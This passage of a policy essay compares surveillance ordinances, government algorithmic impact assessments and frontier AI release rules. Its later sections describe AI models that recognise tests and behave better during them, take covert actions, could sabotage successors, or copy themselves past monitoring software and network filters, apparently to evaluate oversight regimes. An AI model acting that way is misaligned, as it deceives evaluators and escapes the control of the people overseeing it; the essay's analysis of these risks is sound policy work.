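Emergency exceptions let departments lawfully skip the review. Oakland's ordinance allows unapproved use when police believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. They must report each use afterwards. Secure Justice objected to two drone flights in 2020. In January, police used a drone to light the outside of a building during a planned search for which they already had a warrant. In June, they flew one while looking for a missing 12-year-old girl.

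The January flight is the stronger example because it was planned, which left time to ask for approval. Many people would call a missing child an emergency, even though the police report identified no imminent threat. The petition also alleges that neither report reached the council. If so, that is the more serious failure, because a report afterwards is the only check on a department that decides for itself what counts as an emergency.

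In a white paper on these laws that appears in mesazona's *CCOPS Community Control of Police* (2021), Ari Chivukula and Tyler Takemoto found that most of the cities give police broad latitude in urgent situations. They recommend letting residents sue and creating independent oversight bodies.

In October 2022, Detroit's city council voted 5–4 to spend $7 million on expanding ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. Residents sued the following month, arguing that the city had not published its report on the technology at least 14 days before the public hearing, as its surveillance ordinance required.

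A judge can decide a claim like this by comparing two dates, without assessing whether gunshot detection is worth the loss of privacy. This makes a breach easier to prove, but it also limits what residents can win, because a council that loses can publish the report, wait two weeks and hold the same vote again.

### A court that read the assessment

An English court went further and examined what South Wales Police had written about its trials of facial recognition cameras. The cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and immediately deleted those that did not match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras while shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest, challenged the trials. The High Court sided with the police in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled largely for Bridges in August 2020.

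The appeal judges held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. They found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient because it assumed that the force was not infringing the right to privacy, and so failed to deal properly with the risks this discretion created. They also held that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had treated details of its training data as a commercial secret.

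This is a more demanding standard than American courts have applied to privacy impact assessments. The South Wales assessment covered the right technology and was much longer than the State Department's seven paragraphs, but the judges still looked for a specific risk and asked whether the force had addressed it.

However, Bridges lost on the balance of benefits and harms. The court considered the effect on him negligible and rejected the argument that it should also count the effect on the many other people the cameras had scanned. It reasoned that a slight impact did not carry more weight because others had experienced it too, and that balancing benefits and harms was "not a question of simple multiplication".

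A break-even calculation depends on that multiplication. If a scan does two cents of harm, half a million scans do $10,000 of harm, but under the court's approach the total would still count as only two cents. That approach makes some sense in a case about one man's rights, but it would be a poor rule for a city council deciding whether the whole system is worth having. A council that judged each driver's loss separately would find it negligible every time, however many drivers the cameras recorded.

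After the ruling, the police force in South Wales revised its documents and later resumed using facial recognition cameras. Residents got clearer rules about watchlists and locations, which is roughly what to expect from a successful challenge to an assessment.

### Bans that grew out of reviews

The best evidence that these laws constrain the police comes from Oakland. In 2020 the city's privacy commission was reviewing a tool for producing crime analysis reports when members discovered that it included predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. The commission proposed banning predictive policing and biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or other physical features. The city council adopted the bans in January 2021.

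Without the review, the commission would have had little reason to look closely at a tool with such an ordinary purpose. A ban is also much easier to apply than a balancing test, because a volunteer board that lacks the time to assess each new product can at least check whether it predicts crime and refuse it if it does.

Other bans have weaker links to the review process. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance included a ban on facial recognition from the start. Berkeley's council added one in October 2019, about 18 months after passing its own ordinance. Berkeley officials said they had never sought or used the technology, but a public records request showed that the city had previously acquired it. In Washington state, the Clearview discovery helped campaigners win a ban from King County in June 2021. That ban covers the county's agencies but not Seattle's police.

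Reviews also revealed tools that nobody outside government had known about. One member of Seattle's working group learned from the city's inventory that the transport department was tracking cars and people by picking up wireless signals from their devices. The department used the system to manage traffic and may not have thought it needed public discussion.

Southerland compares bans on single technologies to whack-a-mole, since the police can adopt another tool that the ban does not mention. That is a fair objection from someone who wants to end police surveillance, but a short list of bans may achieve more than hundreds of pages of assessments for a city that wants only to keep out the most dangerous tools.

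### San Francisco changes the default

Councils and voters can also relax the rules once they are in force. San Francisco let its police keep using existing technology while reviews were under way, so delays in the reviews did not interrupt its use. By early 2022, more than two years after the ordinance passed, the police had listed 44 technologies and the city had approved policies for two of them. The pandemic caused some of the delay.

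Proposition E, a 2024 measure, lets police use a new tool for up to a year without a policy. After that, they may keep using it unless a majority of the Board of Supervisors passes an ordinance disapproving it. The original law required a majority of the Board to approve a new tool before police could start using it.

This change matters more than the one-year grace period. By the time the supervisors vote, the police will have a year of arrests to cite, while many of the people whose data they collected will not know about the collection. A busy board can also let the police keep using a tool by not acting.

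### Comparing the cases

The table lists four of these cases with the features that might explain their outcomes. The Homeland Security entry covers Kelly's time there.

| Case | Expert inside government | Reviewer's access to records | Right to sue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | No senior specialist | No outside reviewer | None in the statute | Seven paragraphs that omitted the chip |
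| Homeland Security | Yes, reporting to the secretary | Privacy staff inside the programmes | None in the statute | Detailed assessments of the border programme |
| Oakland | Chief privacy officer in the city administration | Had to rely on police and records requests | Yes, with damages | Two bans, repeated breaches alleged |
| Berkeley | Not a feature of the ordinance | Subpoena power since 2021 | Yes, with capped damages | Thin early reviews, detailed objections by 2026 |

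A right to sue explains little by itself about how well agencies comply. Homeland Security produced good assessments without facing lawsuits, and Oakland's police allegedly broke a policy they had adopted to settle a lawsuit. Litigation is still useful after other methods have failed, as Oakland's commission found when it wanted the emails, but it is slow. More than two years passed between Hofer's September 2021 petition and the 2024 settlement.

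Access to records looks more important. A records request exposed the use of Clearview in Seattle, and another showed that State Department officials had known about skimming. Hofer has argued that Oakland's ordinance is failing partly because volunteers cannot see the underlying police data and so cannot confirm what the police tell them. An internal expert can see such data before the agency commits to a design, but a new secretary or mayor can appoint someone less determined.

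None of the four cities in Southerland's study had adopted the model bill's rule that police lose an existing tool if the council does not approve it in time. San Diego had such a rule but postponed it when the deadline approached, so there is no good example of what happens when a city enforces one. Suspending only the tool whose review is overdue, for instance by blocking searches of Oakland's plate reader database until an audit arrived, would be less disruptive than San Diego's rule and perhaps easier to enforce.

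These comparisons cannot establish that any one feature caused the results. Bamberger and Mulligan call their conclusions preliminary, and they chose two departments whose documents they already knew to be very different. Homeland Security was also new and had no settled habits, while the State Department was more than two centuries old. Kelly's independence, her staff and the outside committee all depended heavily on Kelly and Ridge, so the comparison cannot show how a department would do with only one of them.

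All four cities in Southerland's study had advisory boards, so the study cannot show how they would have done without one. Southerland also acknowledges that, in many instances, nobody may ever know whether police gave up a tool because of the law or for some other reason.

Single cases can still disprove a general claim. The State Department's passport shows that an agency with a duty to assess can fail to consider the obvious risk. Oakland's ban on predictive policing shows that a volunteer board can find something important and get the council to act on it. Neither case shows how often such outcomes occur.

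Comparing the number of known violations between cities would be especially misleading. Oakland's list is long partly because its commission kept asking for audits and its chair was willing to sue. A police department in a city without a commission could have skipped the same audits for years with no minutes, petition or settlement to record it.

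## What agencies and developers file before deploying AI

AI impact assessments resemble the privacy assessments that the State Department and Homeland Security wrote two decades ago. An agency describes the system it wants, lists the risks and safeguards, and usually has its own staff check the assessment. Companies that train the most capable AI models publish similar documents when they release a model. Hardly any of these filings have to show that benefits outweigh harms, although US federal agencies had to meet a standard close to that for about a year.

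### Canada's scoring system

Canada requires an assessment for any system that makes administrative decisions about people or helps officials make them. The rule took effect in April 2019, and officials have since revised the questions and the scoring, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and each answer is worth a number of points.

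| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

The risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level. A score up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. A department can reduce its risk score by 15% by earning at least 80% of the mitigation points.

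Suppose a system for screening benefit claims scores 90 on risk, or 53%. That puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, where it may decide claims by itself. With 61 points the department gets no deduction, so a single point, such as one for an audit trail, could remove the requirement that a human decide every claim.

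When a department can't answer a question, the official instructions tell it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about. But on risk questions, a department that never looked for a problem can get a lower risk score than one that looked and found it. Economists make the same mistake when they leave unmeasured harms out of a total.

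Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the official in charge of a programme is responsible for completing and publishing a questionnaire about the planned system. Departments fill it in at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The questionnaire asks why the department wants to automate and who will gain, but the department does not have to show that the gains exceed the risks. A high score brings more duties, such as stricter peer review and, at Level IV, approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

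The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the example of a machine learning system for employment insurance work. The system scored 30 for risk and 29 for mitigation, which put it in Level I, so the department did not have to get a peer review or notify the people affected. On the current scale, 29 would be well under half the mitigation points. A system with a low risk score can proceed with weak safeguards, so a wrong answer to a risk question matters a lot.

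Departments were slow to begin filing assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one had come in, from the Treasury Board itself. The published collection has since grown to a few dozen. Canada's first public register of government AI, released in November 2025, listed more than 400 systems, but many of those don't make decisions about individuals and don't need an assessment, so the gap between the two counts is a poor measure of compliance. Research Money also reports the researcher Fenwick McKelvey's criticisms that a questionnaire is a limited way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation. The published answers do let outsiders check how a department reached its score.

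### What US agencies must file

In the US, the rules come from the White House budget office (OMB). Its memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety, even if a human is involved. The memo lists uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, decisions about benefits, face recognition by law enforcement, and tracking private vehicles over time in public places, as licence plate reader networks do.

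Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment has seven parts:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and the model's suitability
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned safeguards
- a schedule for reassessment
- costs and expected savings
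- comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

Agencies must also monitor the system, train its operators, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate.

M-25-21 tells agencies to stop using AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks, but it does not tell them to compare the remaining risks with the benefits. The Biden administration's March 2024 memo, which M-25-21 replaced, had told agencies not to use an AI system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. The assessment still has sections for benefits and harms, but the official who signs it no longer has to find that the benefits outweigh the harms.

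Each agency's chief AI officer handles much of the enforcement and is responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing its risks. When staff decide that a tool on the list of those presumed to be high-impact is not, they notify this officer in writing. The officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB requires a report on each waiver within 30 days and a new certification every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them.

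Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following these rules. After that they had to stop using any high-impact tool that did not comply.

### The April 2026 deadline

Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, up from about 2,133 the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). They rated 445 of them high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs, as Government Executive (2026) reported. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent copy of the data, lists another 110 that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not, or about one for every four rated high-impact.

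FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies about their compliance and published the findings in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table gives some of the results.

| Agency | High-impact tools | Position just after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Filled in all nine compliance fields for each; moved four other tools out of deployment |
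| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance |
| NASA | 1 | Independent review and monitoring rules unfinished |
| State | 2 | Some requirements met, no information about appeals; a third tool retired |
| EPA | 1 deployed | Some requirements unfinished; another tool relabelled |
| Energy | None deployed after relabelling | Removed the high-impact label from both deployed tools |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Not updated | No new inventory posted |

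Veterans Affairs shows that a large agency can complete the paperwork. It also stopped using four tools, which is the best evidence that the deadline changed something, though the department may already have planned to drop them. A completed field is only weak evidence of a good assessment. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact tool had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review.

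The current count is hard to compare with the previous one. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* reported that by 16 December 2024 agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses that could affect rights or safety, and independent evaluations for more than 70%. The 2024 memo defined that category differently, and agencies have since added well over a thousand uses. The Justice Department gave no update in April. Before then, several of its agencies had described their assessments as still in progress, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

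Waivers have hardly mattered. In the one FedScoop describes, the Energy Department waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had also rated the tool not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. An agency that can avoid an assessment by relabeling a tool or calling it a pilot has little reason to seek a waiver, which it must report to OMB and renew every year.

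### Relabelling at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 high-impact AI uses in its January 2026 inventory and 46 others that it had exempted from the presumption of high impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). That is nearly one exemption for each high-impact use, compared with one for every four across the government.

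One exempted tool, ELITE, was built by the data company Palantir and helps immigration officers find people to arrest. DHS argued that ELITE produces only addresses and that officers decide what to do with them. By that reasoning, a plate reader would also be exempt, because it produces only plate numbers, times and places. The memo's phrase "principal basis" does set a demanding standard, as the department says, but an officer who goes to an address because ELITE supplied it has relied on the software for the most important fact in the file.

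Before the current memo, DHS had already cut the share of its 2024 AI uses that it classed as affecting rights or safety from 33% to 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

DHS posted its overdue AI inventory update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing sections for high-impact tools but had also changed some labels. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025, and erased its risk management entries, which had all read "in progress". Pilots are exempt only if they are limited in scale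 and duration, and OMB still expects safeguards where practicable.

Some changes went in the opposite direction. DHS raised the rating of an airport screening tool and described its safeguards. It also retired ICE's "Hurricane Score", which had been used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. DHS did not say whether the retirement was related to the memo.

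Auditors have found that AI tools can be missing from DHS's public inventory. The department's inspector general identified 66 uses on an internal inventory that DHS had left out of public reporting without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. Lawfare reported that, according to lawsuit records, ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. EconoTimes adds that GAO, Congress's audit office, found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. GAO checked whether DHS had filled in the form, but did not test whether the tools worked or how they affected people.

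### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face or scan their fingerprints, then search government databases for a match. Those databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents began using the app on 20 May 2025, about seven weeks after OMB issued its memo.

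ICE had not finished assessing the app eight months later, though agents were already using it on people in the street. In the January 2026 version of DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the agency marked testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, the fail-safe and the appeal process as in progress. It had already described the expected benefits as faster identification and better organised information, but under potential impacts it wrote that the assessment would identify them.

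The memo requires an agency to complete the assessment before deploying a high-impact tool, but it also gave agencies a year to document compliance. ICE could treat that year as permission to deploy a tool before assessing it. San Diego's grace period for existing surveillance tools had a similar effect, but those tools were in use before the law, whereas Mobile Fortify was new.

ICE also had little first-hand knowledge to put in an assessment. It said in the inventory that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models, which belong to CBP and use technology from the company NEC. Leaving the testing to CBP is sensible if the tests reflect how ICE uses the app. Matching a traveller at an inspection desk is easier than matching someone on a dark street, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

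The privacy review also fell short. A coalition letter from EPIC (2025) describes a short screening document that found the app needed a privacy impact assessment. Privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that existing assessments were enough. The screening document stated that agents would collect faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*.

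When the April deadline passed, the app was still in use and DHS had posted no update. According to EconoTimes, the department stated in an entry dated 12 June that it had established sufficient monitoring for harms to privacy and civil liberties, but it gave no results or error rate. Even if ICE had met every other requirement by then, agents had already been using the app for more than a year. That same month, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to give a face recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand agencies. A city's surveillance ordinance might require its council to approve such an app first. San Diego's might not, because the council has exempted technology that staff use on federal task forces.

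The rule was too weak to stop Mobile Fortify, a case that OMB's own list plainly covers. Nobody outside the executive branch had to approve the app, and the penalty for missing the deadline was that DHS itself was supposed to stop using it. This is one controversial app at one agency, so it doesn't show how often agencies use tools before assessing them.

### Purchases in seven cities

Local governments mostly buy AI from vendors, which changes what they can assess. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Three of the cities had an AI review run by technology staff. A department that wanted a tool filled in a form or opened a ticket, and the reviewers sorted it into low or high risk. One reviewer said the team was "working with very limited capacity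 and resources" and had to decide which systems deserved its time. A low-risk tool could get approval the next day.

Paid staff did the triage that San Diego's privacy board struggled to carry out, but they still relied on first impressions. In many of the cities, the assessment encouraged employees to reduce the risks they had found, but it had no immediate consequence and did not stop a purchase.

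Many tools never reached a reviewer. Most cities let staff buy cheap products with a city payment card, and free products often needed no approval. One city's procurement director explained that these spending thresholds measure risk by dollar value. That works for office chairs, but a free transcription tool can send residents' confidential information to a vendor, as one interviewee discovered. Cities also joined contracts that other governments had already signed, usually without changing the terms.

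Even a full review may come at the wrong time, because cities generally had to sign a contract before they could get access to the system. Staff had to assess it from the vendor's answers, and vendors often left out basic facts unless asked. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor whether it might give residents false information. Several employees regretted their contracts after harms appeared in use.

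Cities that already had privacy programmes or surveillance ordinances asked better questions, such as where training data came from and whether people had consented to its use. This is modest evidence in favour of the older laws, but the cities may have differed in other ways. Johnson and colleagues also found participants through personal contacts, which skewed the sample towards large cities. Small cities probably have less capacity for any review.

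### Fundamental rights assessments in Europe

The European Union's AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. The duty covers most of the uses the Act calls high-risk, including hiring, benefits and policing. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it, along with the other high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027.

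Before the organisation first uses the system, it must describe how and how often it will do so, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harms they could suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It then notifies a national regulator, using a standard questionnaire. The organisation does not need the regulator's approval, and it does not have to describe the benefits or compare them with the harms. Naming the affected groups may still help, because an agency that has listed "tenants with rent arrears" will find it harder to claim later that it did not know the system could harm them.

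### What developers must publish

The laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a report on each such model's intended uses and restrictions when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. These larger developers must also publish and follow a general framework for handling such risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but no official approves the release.

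SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that slightly reduced the privacy of 100 million users would fall outside this definition. The omission is deliberate because the law is meant for disasters, but it means the main state law on frontier models does not require developers to assess diffuse harms.

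The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a real harm-benefit test. It would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and deciding whether a risk is unreasonable usually involves some thought about its benefits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after securing amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the text with rules like California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

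The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most extensive filing requirements. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, normally before putting the model on the market. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and describe the conditions that would invalidate the conclusion. Signing is voluntary, but it is a convenient way to comply with mandatory duties in the AI Act. The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, within limits, and does not have to weigh the benefits.

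All three sets of rules therefore test whether the risk is low enough. One advantage over a balancing test is that a company can't excuse a serious danger by forecasting enormous profits or medical breakthroughs. But this kind of test also lets a company release a model with very little social value as long as the extra risk looks small.

### The case for releasing Claude Opus 4.6

The documents for Claude Opus 4.6, a since-superseded model that the AI company Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, show how a developer argues that a risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections for models that reached certain capability thresholds. The threshold for AI research was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model with that ability might speed up AI development dangerously or gain opportunities to sabotage it.

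The argument in Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) began with automated tests of research skill. The model did so well on most of them that they could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its staff, and none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. On that basis, the company concluded that the model was below the threshold.

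Because the decision was close, Anthropic also wrote a separate report on sabotage. It argued that the model probably had no consistent hidden goals, that it would struggle to carry out complicated sabotage undetected, and that the company's internal monitoring would catch many attempts. It then examined specific ways the model could cause a disaster, such as inserting hidden flaws into its successors or copying itself to outside computers. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic released the model with the same level of protection as earlier ones and published the report several days later.

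This is much more candid than a police department's impact report. Anthropic volunteered that its tests had stopped being useful, and that engineers short of time had used Claude to fix the software that was testing it, which could have let a misaligned model influence its own results. But the decisive evidence was the opinion of 16 Anthropic employees, who knew the model well but also had an interest in its release. A city council would be right to ask for more if the police justified a camera system with a survey of 16 officers.

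Researchers who score developers' disclosures have found large gaps. Companies averaged 41 points out of 100 on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford University and partner institutions, down from 58 the year before. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' safety policies with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and, as with the scorecards for federal rules, a company could raise its score by writing more without making its models safer.

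### Twelve days with the model

Outside testers could supply evidence independent of the developer. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, first received a version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release. It found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo thought the results were weak evidence either way. Apollo gave no formal assessment because learning more would have required substantial further experiments. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model on schedule.

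METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, had about four weeks to test OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training, which can help testers more than an extra week would. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers got less than a week with OpenAI's o3, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. The EU code suggests that 20 working days is adequate for most evaluations.

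The UK government's AI Security Institute, the best-funded such institution, had more than 100 technical staff by late 2025, so staffing is less of a problem there than it was for San Diego's volunteers. But several companies may release models in the same month, each model needs tests for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and evaluators cannot delay a release to finish their work. An evaluator who needs more time than the company allows is in much the same position as San Diego's board after its 90 days ran out, but with a far shorter deadline.

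### Models that recognise a test

Apollo's difficulty arises with more than one company's models. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor had. A test of a licence plate reader is a fair sample of its later behaviour because the reader performs the same way whether or not an auditor is watching, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

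An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. Their tests expose an unsafe model 90% of the time, and a safe model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose that an unsafe model recognises the tests in 80% of cases and behaves well whenever it does. The tests then expose it only 18% of the time, and a pass leaves the chance at:

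(0.1 × 0.82) / (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9) ≈ 8.4%

The evaluators ran the same tests and got the same clean result but learned almost nothing. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model would recognise most of those too.

Recognising a test does not prove that a model would behave badly elsewhere, because a well-behaved model might also notice that a scenario is artificial and say so. But there is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI altered how much models reasoned about being tested. The models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from users, when they reasoned more about being tested, and more when they reasoned less about it.

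Developers can make tests more realistic, or look inside the model for signs of test awareness and suppress them, but each method needs separate evidence that it works. Records of ordinary use are less likely to be distorted by this awareness. They exist only once people are using the model, so they can help correct a release decision but can't justify the initial one.

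## Proposed approval regimes for capable AI

The laws for frontier developers require a company to document a model's risks but let the company decide whether to release it. Several proposals would require outside approval first, as police need in cities with surveillance ordinances. Supporters of these proposals disagree about what a developer should have to prove, and some safety researchers doubt that developers can prove anything useful yet.

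### Licences, drug approval and public votes

In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose presuming a high-risk model unlawful until its developer shows that it is not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. The rule would apply at first to the largest firms' most troubling practices, and reach smaller firms gradually or not at all. Their *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023) turns the presumption into a licensing requirement, under which a developer would have to show an agency that its system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. Of these criteria, appropriateness is the closest to a test of whether the system is worth having. An agency could refuse a licence on that ground to software that purportedly reads job applicants' honesty from their faces, even if the software were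 perfectly secure.

The usual template for such a licence is drug approval. In the United States, a company tests a new drug in stages, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows its sale only if the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell found that this approach suits frontier models poorly in several ways. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can alter a model every week and customers can connect it to new tools, which makes the product hard to define. Regulators also know too little about the possible harms to estimate their probabilities, the harms can spread to people who never used the model, and many companies share the work of building and running it. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule approval out, but they expect regulators to need better tests and experience with lighter rules first.

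Ben Green's proposal for government algorithms is the closest to the surveillance ordinances, on which it is partly modelled. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on officials to supervise an algorithm's decisions. The evidence suggested that people do this poorly, so the policies give false comfort about faulty tools. Green would replace them with a two-stage review. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and supply evidence that any human oversight it promises will work. A democratic body then reviews the justification in public and must approve it before the agency may adopt the algorithm.

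Green's demand for evidence about oversight goes further than any city ordinance described so far. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a system scores above a certain risk level, but a department doesn't have to show that the human catches the system's mistakes. Green would require the department to test this experimentally before using the system.

### A safety case, step by step

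A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required them for offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes how this approach would work for AI. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it failed, it would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

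In a hypothetical case, a company wants to run a new coding agent on its own network and must show that the chance of the agent copying itself to outside computers is below 1 in 1,000 a year. The company identifies three events that would all have to happen for the agent to copy itself, and estimates a maximum probability for each.

| Event | Evidence | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to copy itself | Tests of its behaviour and records from earlier versions | 5% |
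| The monitoring software misses the attempt | Staff stage 29 attempts, and the software catches them all | 10% |
| The network's filter lets the copy out | Hired hackers attack the filter | 10% |

The company multiplies the ceilings:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

The agent passes, but a reviewer can now see which assumptions to question. An agent that can fool the monitor may also be able to get past the filter. If it gets past the filter half the time after fooling the monitor, the result is 1 in 400 and the case fails. The reviewer could also doubt the 5%, since an agent that recognises a test may behave well only during it. The 29 staged attempts are only just enough, because a monitor that missed 10% of attempts would still catch 29 in a row about one time in twenty. To support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, staff would have to stage almost 3,000 attempts,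 and those attempts would have to resemble what the agent would really do.

Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Approval would therefore come down to unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to carry on, and auditors might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Companies would then continue as before "with a stamp of approval". City councils have approved licence plate readers in much this way after their advisers objected. A police impact report that lists "training" and "technical limits" gives a reviewer nothing specific to dispute.

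Westover prefers cruder limits in the meantime. A law could forbid companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or limit how much computing power they use for that research. An inspector can check a date or an amount of computing power without judging anyone's argument, just as Oakland's volunteers can apply a ban on predictive policing without weighing its merits. But such rules would also hold back safe work.

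### The plans of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading developers published plans to limit their own work. One was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for slower progress in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law to achieve this. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would run mandatory tests. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block any release, training run or internal use that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public".

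Starting the duty at training is sensible because refusing a model is much harder once a developer has spent a great deal of money training it. For the same reason, the ACLU's model bill requires approval before a police department applies for a grant. Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and to leave companies liable for harm even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses his passages on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

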